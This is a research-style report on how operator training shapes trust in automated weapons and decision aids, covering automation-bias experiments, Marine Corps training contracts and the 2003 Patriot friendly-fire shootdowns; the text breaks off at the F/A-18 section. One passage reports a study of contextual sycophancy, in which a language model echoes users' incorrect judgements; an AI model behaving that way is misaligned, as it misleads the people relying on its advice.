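# Operator training and trust in automated weapons and decision aids when the vendor writes the course

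## What operator trust is, and who writes the training

An operator is a person who runs or supervises an automated system and can accept, reject or stop its actions. Operator training is the instruction they receive before and during that work. Some of these systems are weapons, such as an air-defence battery that can track an aircraft, classify it and fire on it with little help from its crew. Others are decision aids, such as software that marks possible targets on satellite images. A decision aid recommends, ranks or classifies, while a person formally decides. With both kinds of system, the operator is there partly to catch the system's mistakes, and so needs a fair idea of when it makes them.

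New operators have no experience with a system, so their first ideas about it come from its reputation, their colleagues and the training course. The company that develops or sells the system (the vendor) often contributes to that course, because at delivery nobody else knows the product as well. The vendor also earns money when buyers think highly of the product. Armed forces can turn to other sources of training, such as their own schools, government laboratories and training firms that do not make the equipment.

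### Trust and reliance

Research on this problem predates current AI. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) described two ways people go wrong with automation: misuse, which is relying on it too much, and disuse, which is neglecting it, commonly after too many false alarms. They used a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for the effect on human performance. Riley worked for Honeywell, which makes cockpit equipment. The Army Research Laboratory soon adopted these terms. In the laboratory's *A Framework of Automation Use*, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) reported that operators often under-use automated aids and often rely on them too heavily.

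*Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See (2004) that later work still cites for its definitions, distinguishes trust from reliance. It defines trust as an attitude, the operator's view of how far the system will help when the outcome is uncertain and the operator has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system or overriding it. In their account, information and experience form beliefs, which feed trust. Trust then shapes an intention, which becomes an action if circumstances allow.

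Circumstances often keep operators from relying on a system they trust. They may, for example, have no time to switch it on. Reliance also depends on self-confidence. Lee and See report that people who doubt the machine and believe in their own skill tend to take manual control, while people with little confidence in themselves tend to hand over to the machine. A course can therefore change how much crews rely on automation without changing their trust in it, for instance by giving them enough manual practice that they feel able to do without it.

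Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the current conditions. Over-trust is trust above that level. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation failed, until it ran aground. Under-trust is trust below that level. Some paper-mill workers, for example, rejected automated controllers and lost whatever benefit the controllers offered.

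Two further terms describe what operators do. Automation bias is following wrong machine advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. Algorithm aversion is the opposite, rejecting correct machine advice. Over-trust makes automation bias more likely and under-trust makes algorithm aversion more likely, but an exhausted operator with ten seconds to decide may follow bad advice without trusting it much.

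An operator's chance to correct the machine also depends on the division of labour between them. Under supervisory control, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and intervenes when needed, so doing nothing amounts to consent. With a decision aid, nothing should happen until the person agrees.

A course has to get more than the average level of trust right. Suppose a radar classifies jets well and small drones badly. An operator who trusts it moderately on everything trusts it too little on jets and too much on drones. Lee and See therefore ask for trust that is specific to each function and changes with the situation. They sort the information that supports trust into performance (what the automation does, and how dependably), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). On this basis, they tentatively recommend teaching operators the system's expected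 reliability, its mechanisms, its intended use, and how different situations change what it can do. They also tell designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. A course meant to win over sceptical users can easily lose that distinction.

Trust can be called calibrated only if someone can find out whether the machine was right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have stretched the idea to decisions that can't be checked this way because the goals and options are unclear. Their objection has more force for software that proposes a plan of attack than for software that judges whether a track is a friendly aircraft, since investigators can usually establish afterwards what the aircraft was. They also point out that experimenters commonly measure trust by counting how often people follow the advice, which measures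 reliance rather than trust. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, likewise warn that the trust people report can differ from the trust they demonstrate.

### Why the right level of trust depends on the situation

Take an alarm that monitors radar tracks. It sounds for 95% of hostile tracks and, wrongly, for 5% of friendly ones. How far should an operator believe it? The two percentages do not settle the question, because the answer also depends on how many of the tracks are hostile to begin with (the base rate). If *p* is the hostile share, the chance that an alarm is right is

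0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)).

The same arithmetic, counted out over 10,000 tracks:

| | Half of tracks hostile | One in 20 hostile | One in 100 hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks | 5,000 | 500 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 4,750 | 475 | 95 |
| False alarms | 250 | 475 | 495 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 95% | 50% | 16% |
| Hostile tracks with no alarm | 250 | 25 | 5 |

The equipment is identical in all three columns, so a vendor could accurately print "95% detection, 5% false alarms" in the manual for each. But a crew that trains where half the tracks are hostile learns, correctly, that an alarm nearly always means an enemy. If that crew then works in a crowded sky where one track in a hundred is hostile, about five in six alarms will be for friendly tracks, so the course will have taught the crew to trust alarms too much. To make alarms 95% reliable there, engineers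 would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one friendly track in 20 to about one in 2,000.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that even a sensitive collision alarm in a car, with a low false-alarm rate, will seldom signal a real collision, because collisions are rare.

Crews can also make the opposite error. Those who learn the job when few tracks are hostile find that most alarms are false, and they may keep doubting alarms in a battle where most are true. The absence of an alarm is also less reassuring in battle. A track without an alarm is hostile about once in 1,900 cases when one track in a hundred is hostile, but once in 20 when half are.

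An operator should still pay attention to an alarm that is right 16% of the time. It has raised the chance of an enemy from one in 100 to about one in six, which is ample reason to look again but far from enough to justify firing. A useful course would teach that intermediate response and include enough friendly tracks for students to practise it. Training time is expensive, though, and an hour spent mostly on harmless traffic can look wasted.

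The example is also easier than real conditions because it holds the two error rates fixed. Weather, jamming or an unfamiliar type of aircraft can change those rates too.

### How a course comes to exist

Marine Corps Systems Command's *Performance Work Statement Ground Based Air Defense Systems New Equipment Training* (2021) is an unusually detailed public account of how a military course is developed. New equipment training is the first course a unit gets when a system or major upgrade arrives. The document sets out what a contractor must do to train Marines to use a family of weapons against drones and aircraft. The largest is MADIS, a pair of vehicles carrying Stinger missiles, guns, radar and electronic-warfare equipment.

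Much of the information in a course comes from the vendor, such as manuals, descriptions of how the system works, and records of how it fails. Sometimes supplying this information is the vendor's only part in the course. A separate contract document from Marine Corps Systems Command, for air command-and-control systems, lists the original manufacturer's training documents among the material that applies to the work, along with documentation updated for engineering changes. Whoever writes the lessons depends on that material. If it leaves out a failure mode (a particular way a system can go wrong), an independent author may have no way of knowing.

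For the air-defence courses, the contractor then turns government job data into a list of critical tasks, derives learning objectives from them, and writes tests, lesson plans and student guides based on those objectives. The government sees most of these as an outline, then in two drafts, and must approve the final version. The criteria for choosing tasks include difficulty, importance, frequency and criticality. A rare malfunction scores low on frequency but may score very high on criticality, so whether crews ever rehearse it can depend on one curriculum writer's judgement and one official's review.

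The contractor hired to train MADIS operators writes the lessons, teaches them and tests the students. Marine Corps Systems Command capped the course at 280 hours over 35 working days, for at most 24 students, and wanted at least three-quarters of it to be hands-on. Whether the contractor counts as a vendor depends on who wins the work. An earlier U.S. Marine Corps (2021) notice seeking interested firms marked the work for small businesses. That would keep large weapons makers from leading the contract, but the notice did not award it.

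Other systems in the same document show other arrangements:

- For a commercial tower that detects small drones, the manufacturer teaches the course. The contractor adds no more than 12 hours on the electronic-warfare equipment that defeats them.
- For a laser weapon, a Navy laboratory, the Naval Surface Warfare Center at Dahlgren, wrote the course and teaches it, and the Marine Corps expected an Army office to cover the command-and-control software. The contractor only sends an observer and files a report.
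- For a virtual-reality Stinger trainer, the contractor updates a draft course and teaches it, the manufacturer validates the package, and a government representative verifies it before the first class.

A single office, buying for one branch of one service, had a manufacturer teach in one case and check in another. In a third case, the manufacturer neither wrote nor taught the training.

After the first courses end, the military's permanent schools and the units themselves have to continue the training. One way to hand it over is a train-the-trainer course, which prepares instructors who then teach the operators. The Marine Corps contract includes a version for instructors and key personnel. The contract also gives each unit a master copy of the lesson files and gives the government unlimited rights to the technical data that the contractor develops or delivers. The original author's choices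 can therefore remain in the training after that author's contract ends, but the government is free to change them.

Soldiers don't necessarily write the courses at military schools either. CALIBRE, a services firm, lists a contract to develop doctrine, instruction and training products for the Army's Fires Center of Excellence, which trains artillery and air-defence troops. The contract ran from 2020 to 2025 with a ceiling of $247 million. CALIBRE sells services under this contract, and hiring course writers this way is different from asking a missile's maker to write the course on that missile.

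Once in the unit, operators learn through practice instead of instruction. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, described Marines finishing their MADIS training with a live-fire event against aerial targets. Between such events, units use simulators, and the alarm example applies here too. The Stinger trainer comes with default scenarios, and instructors can build more. A unit that never builds its own will practise with whatever mix of friendly and hostile aircraft the developer chose.

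Under the 2021 work statement, the contractor writes the question bank, the quizzes and the checklists for practical tasks. The course ends with an exercise of up to 16 hours, and the contractor and the government choose its tasks together. A contractor's representative and a uniformed member of the programme office both sign the certificate, and the contractor reports the passing rates. The requirements for the test package don't include a question on how often the system is wrong or in which conditions, though the task list could still lead an author to write one. A Marine might therefore pass by operating the equipment correctly while trusting it too much or too little.

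The last step repeats for as long as the system is in service. Marine Corps Systems Command told the contractor to expect quarterly security updates and a yearly software update from the companies that integrate the systems. The contractor works out how each change affects the lessons, and the government decides whether experienced operators need "delta training", a short course on the differences. For MADIS, this training was allowed only for major changes and could take at most 24 hours per event per year. Even this is more than car owners get. Kahn and colleagues describe how Tesla answered a recall of two million vehicles in December 2023 with a software update to its driver-assistance system. Drivers received a text summary they could skip, but no training or test.

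### Two questions to keep apart

Training may shape how much operators trust a system, and therefore how much they rely on it. Researchers can test this by giving similar people different instruction on the same system, and accident investigators can compare what crews had learned with what they did. Kahn and colleagues compare whole organisations. They argue that the Army's practices with the Patriot missile system, whose crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, biased operators towards the machine, while the Navy's practices with its Aegis combat system biased them towards human judgement. The two services differed in doctrine, procedures and certification as well as training.

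The other question is whether it matters who writes the training. To settle this, researchers would need to compare a vendor's course with an independent one for the same system, with similar students, and measure how well each group's trust follows the system's actual reliability. A poor vendor course is not enough evidence on its own, because an independent author with the same manual, deadline and 35 days might have left out the same things, and a government lab might know less about the software's faults than the engineers who wrote it.

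## How teaching changes reliance: the experiments

Most of the people in the experiments on whether training shapes reliance are students, and most of the lessons are short. The study closest to a military operator's work comes from Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, who compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education. (Kahn also led the comparison of Patriot and Aegis practices.)

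### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's, based on the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. A supposed teammate, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave advice, and participants could keep or change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Everyone did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones, the last five of which were harder.

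On the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and civilians in 9.0%. Those totals include trials where the advice was right and this mistake was impossible. When only trials with wrong advice are counted, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups. By both measures, cadets showed about half as much automation bias as civilians.

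Cadets did no better than civilians on algorithm aversion. They rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin conclude that whatever protected cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to take good advice. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the counts suggest that "rejecting" correct advice includes keeping an answer that already agreed with it. The cadets' figure is 229 of 516 trials. If the advice was right in about half of those trials, cadets "rejected" correct advice nearly 90% of the time, which makes sense only if many of them had the right answer from the start. Cadets were also much better at the task in practice, so they had fewer wrong answers to correct. They may have taken the advice more readily than civilians when they needed it.

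The researchers also varied one sentence about the adviser, telling participants either that it had "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions" or that its testing and training were unfinished. Across AI and human advisers combined, cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases after the first description and 4.6% after the second. The figures for the matched civilians were 11.7% and 11.4%.

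Cadets were nearly twice as willing to change their minds when the adviser was described as "extensively tested". Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin see this as good calibration because cadets gave more weight to an adviser with a better testing record, which is sensible outside the laboratory. In this experiment, though, chance decided whether the advice was right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one.

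Whoever writes a training course chooses descriptions like "extensively tested", which can be true and still leave out what the tests found, in which conditions, and how often the system failed. That description also worked best on people who had learned to care about testing. The effect was about four decisions in a hundred, but that number needs some care because the study's descriptive statistics put overall switching at 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, about double the rates in the main comparison. The difference between the two descriptions is more dependable than the exact switching rates.

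Did West Point's training cause the cadets' better record with wrong advice? The study can't settle that, as its authors acknowledge, because nobody assigned people to West Point at random. The groups differed in several other ways:

- Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and civilians 52%, barely better than guessing.
- Among the cadets 72% were men, compared with 43% of the civilians.
- The cadets were all at one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries.
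- The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, by which time far more people had used AI tools.

The gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, sex, age and AI background. But AI background predicted nothing in that analysis, which counts against the idea that lessons about AI made the difference. General military training, the kind of person West Point admits, or taking an aircraft-identification task more seriously would explain the result about as well. The two groups' average scores for trust in AI were nearly identical (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), so whatever made the cadets different affected their reliance more than their stated trust.

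The civilians came from an earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn (2024), *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, which ran the same task with 9,000 adults. In the full sample, the description of the adviser's testing did make a significant difference. As Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin summarise it, the earlier study also found that automation bias follows something like the Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which people who know a little about AI are overconfident, rather than falling steadily as people learn more. A short introductory course could then make a complete novice more prone to automation bias, but this is an inference from a survey, since Horowitz and Kahn measured what people already knew and taught them nothing about AI. Few of their participants knew much about it, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

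### Warning people about failures, or letting them practise with some

The easiest way to teach people about an aid's flaws is to tell them that it has some. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether such a warning works as well as experiencing the flaws. In their experiment, 24 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and proposed a repair. The students had to carry out the repair themselves, and could check whether the aid was right by looking at tank levels, flow rates and other readings.

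The experimenters told every student that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for half of the students and missed two of the ten faults for the rest. The second group kept a record of the faults they noticed, and the experimenters reviewed it with them after each 20-minute unit, so none of them could finish training unaware of the misses.

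Both groups then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly, then missed one, missed another later, and misdiagnosed the last.

| Failure in the test | Students who made the error: warning only | Students who made the error: warning plus practice with misses |
|---|---|---|
| First missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| False diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

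The warning did little for students who had never seen the aid fail, as four in five of them overlooked the first miss. By the second miss they had almost caught up with the other group, so they learned from one real failure what they had not learned from the warning. Students can learn this safely in a simulator, but for an air-defence crew the first thing the system misses might be an incoming missile. Practising with failures lets crews experience their first one in training.

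The last row shows that practice with missed alarms gave no protection against a wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper (2006) that found the reverse, in which students who practised with false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't watch the system any more closely while the aid was silent. People seem to learn about the particular failure they have met. Lee and See wanted trust to be specific to each function in this way. A course therefore has to include a failure of every function that matters, which its author can do only with a full list of the ways the system fails.

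Students who caught the false diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. But about a fifth of those who followed it did so even though they had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong.

The experiment was very small. After one student was excluded for not following instructions, each group had about a dozen people, so a single person could move a percentage by nine or ten points. The difference at the first miss is large enough to hold up despite the small groups. The finding of no difference for false diagnoses is less certain, because a study this small could easily miss a moderate benefit. Students also took the test on the same day they learned about the aid.

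In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey used a similar task and varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and whether the failure was their first or second. They report that failures had stronger effects than good experiences. If so, a few well-chosen failures could change a trainee's behaviour more than many extra hours with a working system.

Training can also make people rely too much on a system if every demonstration succeeds. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was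 wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The ten correct suggestions resemble a sales demonstration, or a course whose author has left the system's errors out of the exercises. But the experiment had no comparison group that saw a few mistakes at the start, so we can't tell how much of the drop in accuracy came from the ten correct suggestions.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), an older review of the research, is more pessimistic. It concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Manzey had co-written the spacecraft experiments, which did find a benefit from one kind of practice. Those experiments also partly support the review. The results for students who only heard a warning fit its conclusion about instructions,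 and three-quarters of all participants followed the false diagnosis whatever their training. But practice with missed alarms cut errors at the first miss by more than 60 percentage points, so the review's conclusion holds up better as a warning against expecting training to remove the problem than as a claim that training makes no difference.

### General lessons about AI

Many organisations teach people about AI in general instead of about the specific aid they use. These lessons explain how language models work, why they make things up and how to question them. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a very short version on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. They randomly assigned the students to read either a full text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it wisely,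 or only a general introduction. The students then solved eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer, which was wrong for four of the puzzles.

The full text was meant to reduce over-trust, but it mainly produced algorithm aversion. Students who had read it accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. They also rejected 37% of the correct answers, compared with 19%, and that difference was statistically significant.

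How much this matters depends on how often the aid is right. Suppose that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. With half the answers wrong, students who read the full text made the wrong choice about the advice 43% of the time, and the others 38%. But an aid that is wrong half the time would hardly be worth buying. If it were right nine times in ten and the students behaved the same way, the rates would be 38% with the full text and 23% without it. On these figures, the full text would reduce mistakes only if the aid was wrong more than about 71% of the time. Mistakes with weapons are not equally bad, and an army might accept much more hesitation to avoid shooting down one of its own aircraft, but it should know that the added caution can also mean rejecting more correct advice.

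The text took about four minutes to read. Its readers reported knowing more than the other group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but they did not report learning significantly more about its limits. So the experiment may have tested a lesson that failed to teach its main point. Puppart and Aru cite two short texts that worked better. Morrill and Noetel (2023) found that a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Chiang and Yin (2021) reduced over-reliance with a short text cautioning that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data, which gave readers a specific condition to look for.

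Longer teaching looks somewhat better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a study of 116 French pupils, researchers held a two-hour workshop on questioning a language model, two days before a science task. Pupils who attended gave better answers and judged the model's output better. The workshop was much longer than the four-minute text, but it was also a different kind of lesson, with younger students and another task, so length may not be the reason.

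Unlike with a radar alarm, an operator's own words can change a language model's advice. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied conversations in which people's mistakes entered the model's answers, making both the feedback and the final decisions worse. A lesson on AI and on writing better prompts made the model less likely to copy people's incorrect rankings directly, but did not stop their errors from spreading through the conversation. An operator who tells a chatbot which target looks most dangerous, and then treats its agreement as a second opinion, has the same problem. Training can teach the operator to ask before offering a view, but Koyuturk and colleagues think the systems also need to change.

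### Doctors who had already taken a course

Doctors are a useful comparison for military operators because they too answer for their decisions and often have little time. A trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, enrolled 44 doctors in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

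Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the suggestions unchanged for half the doctors and planted errors in three of the six cases for the other half. Three other doctors then graded the reasoning without knowing which group it came from. The average score was 84.9% with unchanged suggestions and 73.3% with flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Because only half the cases contained errors, the drop on those cases was probably about twice as large.

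NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants used the model's suggestions, though they didn't have to. Leaving the choice to doctors who had studied the model's weaknesses was evidently not enough protection.

The trial cannot show whether training reduced automation bias, because the researchers randomised the errors and gave every doctor the same training, leaving no untrained group to compare. Untrained doctors might have lost 25 points, or the same 14 that the trained doctors lost. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 doctors, also enrolled only people with AI training. The Pakistani trial does show that a large amount of automation bias remained after 20 hours of training, far more than most of these experiments offered.

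Weak evidence suggests that familiarity with machine learning helps. Puppart and Aru cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues (2021) in which clinicians who said they were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation than those who were "extremely familiar". But clinicians who take an interest in machine learning may differ from their colleagues in other ways, just as cadets differ from civilians. To measure a course's effect, a hospital would have to give it to a randomly chosen half of its doctors and plant the same errors in the AI's recommendations to all of them.

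### Disclosing limits without teaching distrust

A course author could also be frank about the particular system's limits. Ventura and colleagues tested this with 418 British adults who rated an AI's predictions about skin lesions. They wrote five introductions to the AI. One gave no examples, and others showed confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. The frankest version also showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could sharply change the prediction.

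Choosing flattering or unflattering examples made no detectable difference. Only the demonstration of limits changed how people rated individual predictions compared with the version without examples, and it did so inconsistently across measures. It had no lasting effect on overall trust in the system once the researchers allowed for how trusting people had been beforehand. Participants gave ratings but never had to act on a prediction, so the experiment measures trust, not reliance.

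Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of 15 cases explained about 31% of the variation in how closely people's case ratings matched the AI's performance, while the introduction added about 3%. Part of that gap arises because the AI did better on some sets than others, so people who gave every set the same rating would still look well calibrated on one and badly calibrated on another. The gap was much smaller for the ratings themselves, with 6.4% for the cases and 5.4% for the introduction.

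Calibration also did not improve as people worked through the 15 cases. This conflicts less with the spacecraft experiment than it seems to, because the researchers did not tell participants which predictions were right, whereas the engineering students learned what they had missed after every unit. An operator can learn little from 15 predictions without answers, and the same would apply to a simulator exercise without a proper debrief.

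If disclosure is too weak, a course author could tell people outright to be suspicious. Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested this in *Interacting with fallible AI* with 131 people who sorted geometric shapes or told real photographs from AI-generated ones. Participants did the task alone, then again on another day with advice from a pretend AI. Everyone was told that the AI was good but made some errors, and half were also told to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. The advice's accuracy started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45%, and then recovered.

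The suspicious group accepted 44% of the wrong advice and the other group 46%. Both accepted about 85% of the correct advice. A more sensitive analysis, which adjusted for how well each person had done without help, found that the suspicious group benefited slightly less from correct advice and was harmed at most slightly less by wrong advice. The study was in effect four small experiments, and the instruction helped in only one of them. This is unsurprising, since the instruction gave people no way to tell good advice from bad.

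Teaching can also change reliance more selectively. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, by Ayre, Taba and colleagues, reports an experiment in which Australian adults without university education saw either a short animation or a set of images about using ChatGPT for health questions. In the analysis of 592 people, both groups became less willing than the control group to ask it higher-risk questions, where a bad answer could do harm, but their willingness to ask lower-risk questions stayed the same. This is roughly how calibrated trust should work, with more caution only where it is needed. But the study measured intentions on a questionnaire, and people may behave differently when they are worried and the chatbot is already open.

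Practice with failures can also lead to under-trust. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, asked people to review a simulated system that drew boxes around objects in pictures. Some only marked each result right or wrong. Others had to correct the boxes themselves, and they judged the system significantly less accurate, although its accuracy was the same for everyone. All the participants wrongly thought it was getting worse over time. Correcting the system had no such effect when the task was to choose the most relevant words in a text, where opinions can reasonably differ.

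Marking objects in images is close to what operators of some military decision aids do, so a course built around fixing the aid's mistakes could leave them thinking the aid is worse than it is. The spacecraft experiment does not rule this out, because its students encountered misses at similar rates in practice (a fifth of faults) and in the test (a seventh). A system that fails once in a thousand uses would be harder to teach. An instructor who waits for a natural failure may never see one, and planting enough failures to be memorable makes them look common. The instructor could plant failures and then state the true rate, but none of these experiments compared that with planting failures alone.

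### How long it lasts, and who does the teaching

The longest stated gap between lesson and test was two days, in the French workshop. The spacecraft students learned and took the test on the same day, and the Estonian students went straight from the text to the puzzles. The West Point cadets had trained for years, but that study can't separate the effect of their training from everything else about them. These experiments therefore don't show whether the benefits last through the months an operator may spend with a system between courses, usually watching it work.

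None of the experiments varied who gave the training. Researchers wrote or chose the lessons, and they had no product to sell. A buyer can learn from the experiments that planted failures work better than warnings, but not whether a vendor would plant fewer of them, or whether students would believe a vendor less when it described its own product's faults.

A trial could distinguish between those two possibilities. The vendor and an independent group would each write a course on the same decision aid, of the same length and from the same technical documents. Researchers would then randomly assign operators to four groups, one for each combination of course and instructor, with instructors also drawn from the vendor or an independent group. Comparing results by course and by instructor would separate the effect of who wrote the material from the effect of who taught it. A further group could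 take an independent course written without the vendor's failure records, to measure how much difference access to those records makes.

The test would need a realistic mix of hostile and friendly tracks and some failures that the aid does not flag, and the examiners would need to know which advice was correct. Examiners who did not know which course each operator had taken would record how often operators followed wrong advice, rejected correct advice, and failed to notice when the aid missed an alarm. They would also ask operators how reliable they thought the aid was in each condition, and would repeat the test six months later.

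Such a trial would be feasible but would need many operators. If the two courses differed as much as cadets and civilians did, operators would follow wrong advice 8% of the time after one course and 18% after the other. With each operator facing wrong advice once, researchers would need about 180 people per course for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. In classes of 24, the limit for the Marines' MADIS course, that would take 15 classes across both courses. Detecting a difference half as large would take more than 800 people per course. Testing each operator several times would reduce these numbers, but differences between classes and instructors would increase them.

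Even a clear result would cover only one vendor and one independent author, and either might be unusually good at teaching. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison with several systems before they could say much about vendors in general. A much easier start would be to rerun the West Point survey, which took cadets a median of 12 minutes, and attribute the claim of extensive testing to the manufacturer for half of them and to a government laboratory for the rest. This would show whether future officers trust the claim less when it comes from the seller, but it would not test the teaching itself.

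## What crews practise: the Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Army crews shot down two friendly aircraft with Patriot, a ground-based system of radars, computers and guided missiles for destroying aircraft and incoming missiles. The aircraft were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and the three men aboard them died. The other nine targets that US Patriot units engaged in the war were Iraqi ballistic missiles. The crews had trained for months, whereas most of the experiments on training gave people a few minutes or hours of teaching. Investigators found fault with what the crews had learned.

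Much of what the public knows about that training comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the laboratory to examine the human side of the shootdowns. The Army's board of inquiry wrote classified reports, so its criticisms are public mainly where Hawley quotes them. Hawley was not neutral, because he had warned the Army about automatic firing in 1992 and the shootdowns seemed to prove him right. But a British inquiry and a Pentagon advisory panel reached similar conclusions about training, which makes his account easier to trust.

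### Semi-automatic and automatic fire

Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, it is a decision aid, because the computer tracks and classifies targets but does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, the computer fires unless an operator stops it, so the crew has only supervisory control.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls an engineer at the prime contractor telling him that the designers had adapted the logic for Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system that the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once Safeguard had permission to engage, its computer controlled most of the battle. Hawley considers that a reasonable choice for a nuclear war, in which commanders would accept very high risks. Patriot works lower down, in airspace that friendly aircraft also use, where there are far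 more opportunities to misidentify objects.

The automatic mode also gave operators few ways to influence an engagement except to stop it. Hawley's early studies supported the view that the mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft because its rules could not reliably handle ambiguous situations. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told units not to use it. The mode was included because its logic already existed and might help in some Cold War emergencies.

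Ballistic missiles changed the Army's mind about automatic fire. From 1988 it upgraded Patriot to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to work through each step of an engagement. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scuds. Automatic fire solved a real problem, and critics of the crews' reliance on it have to explain what else the crews should have done when a missile was seconds away.

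### The Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, the Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to their base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The crew's screen displayed the symbol for such a missile, coming straight at them.

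Patriot then sent an electronic IFF ("identification friend or foe") challenge, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. It received no answer, and the crew fired in self-defence, killing both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams.

Several other protections had already failed:

- The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display.
- The battery could send encrypted IFF challenges, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted type that all coalition aircraft used.
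- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
- The criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

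The board also named training as a contributory factor. Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". This crew was fully trained, but its lessons had focused on recognising generic threats, not on Iraqi ones or false alarms. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command agreed that the crew had followed existing procedures when it fired.

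The RAF board believed that if the crew had held fire, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. This is the best evidence that different training might have saved the aircraft. A crew that had practised with descending jets that looked like missiles would have had a reason to wait. But waiting is dangerous if the target really is a missile, and investigators disagree about how much time there was. The RAF board estimated that the crew had about a minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may refer to different parts of the engagement. A minute would have been long enough to radio the neighbouring battery, but in ten seconds the crew could have done little except what it had drilled.

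### The F/A-18

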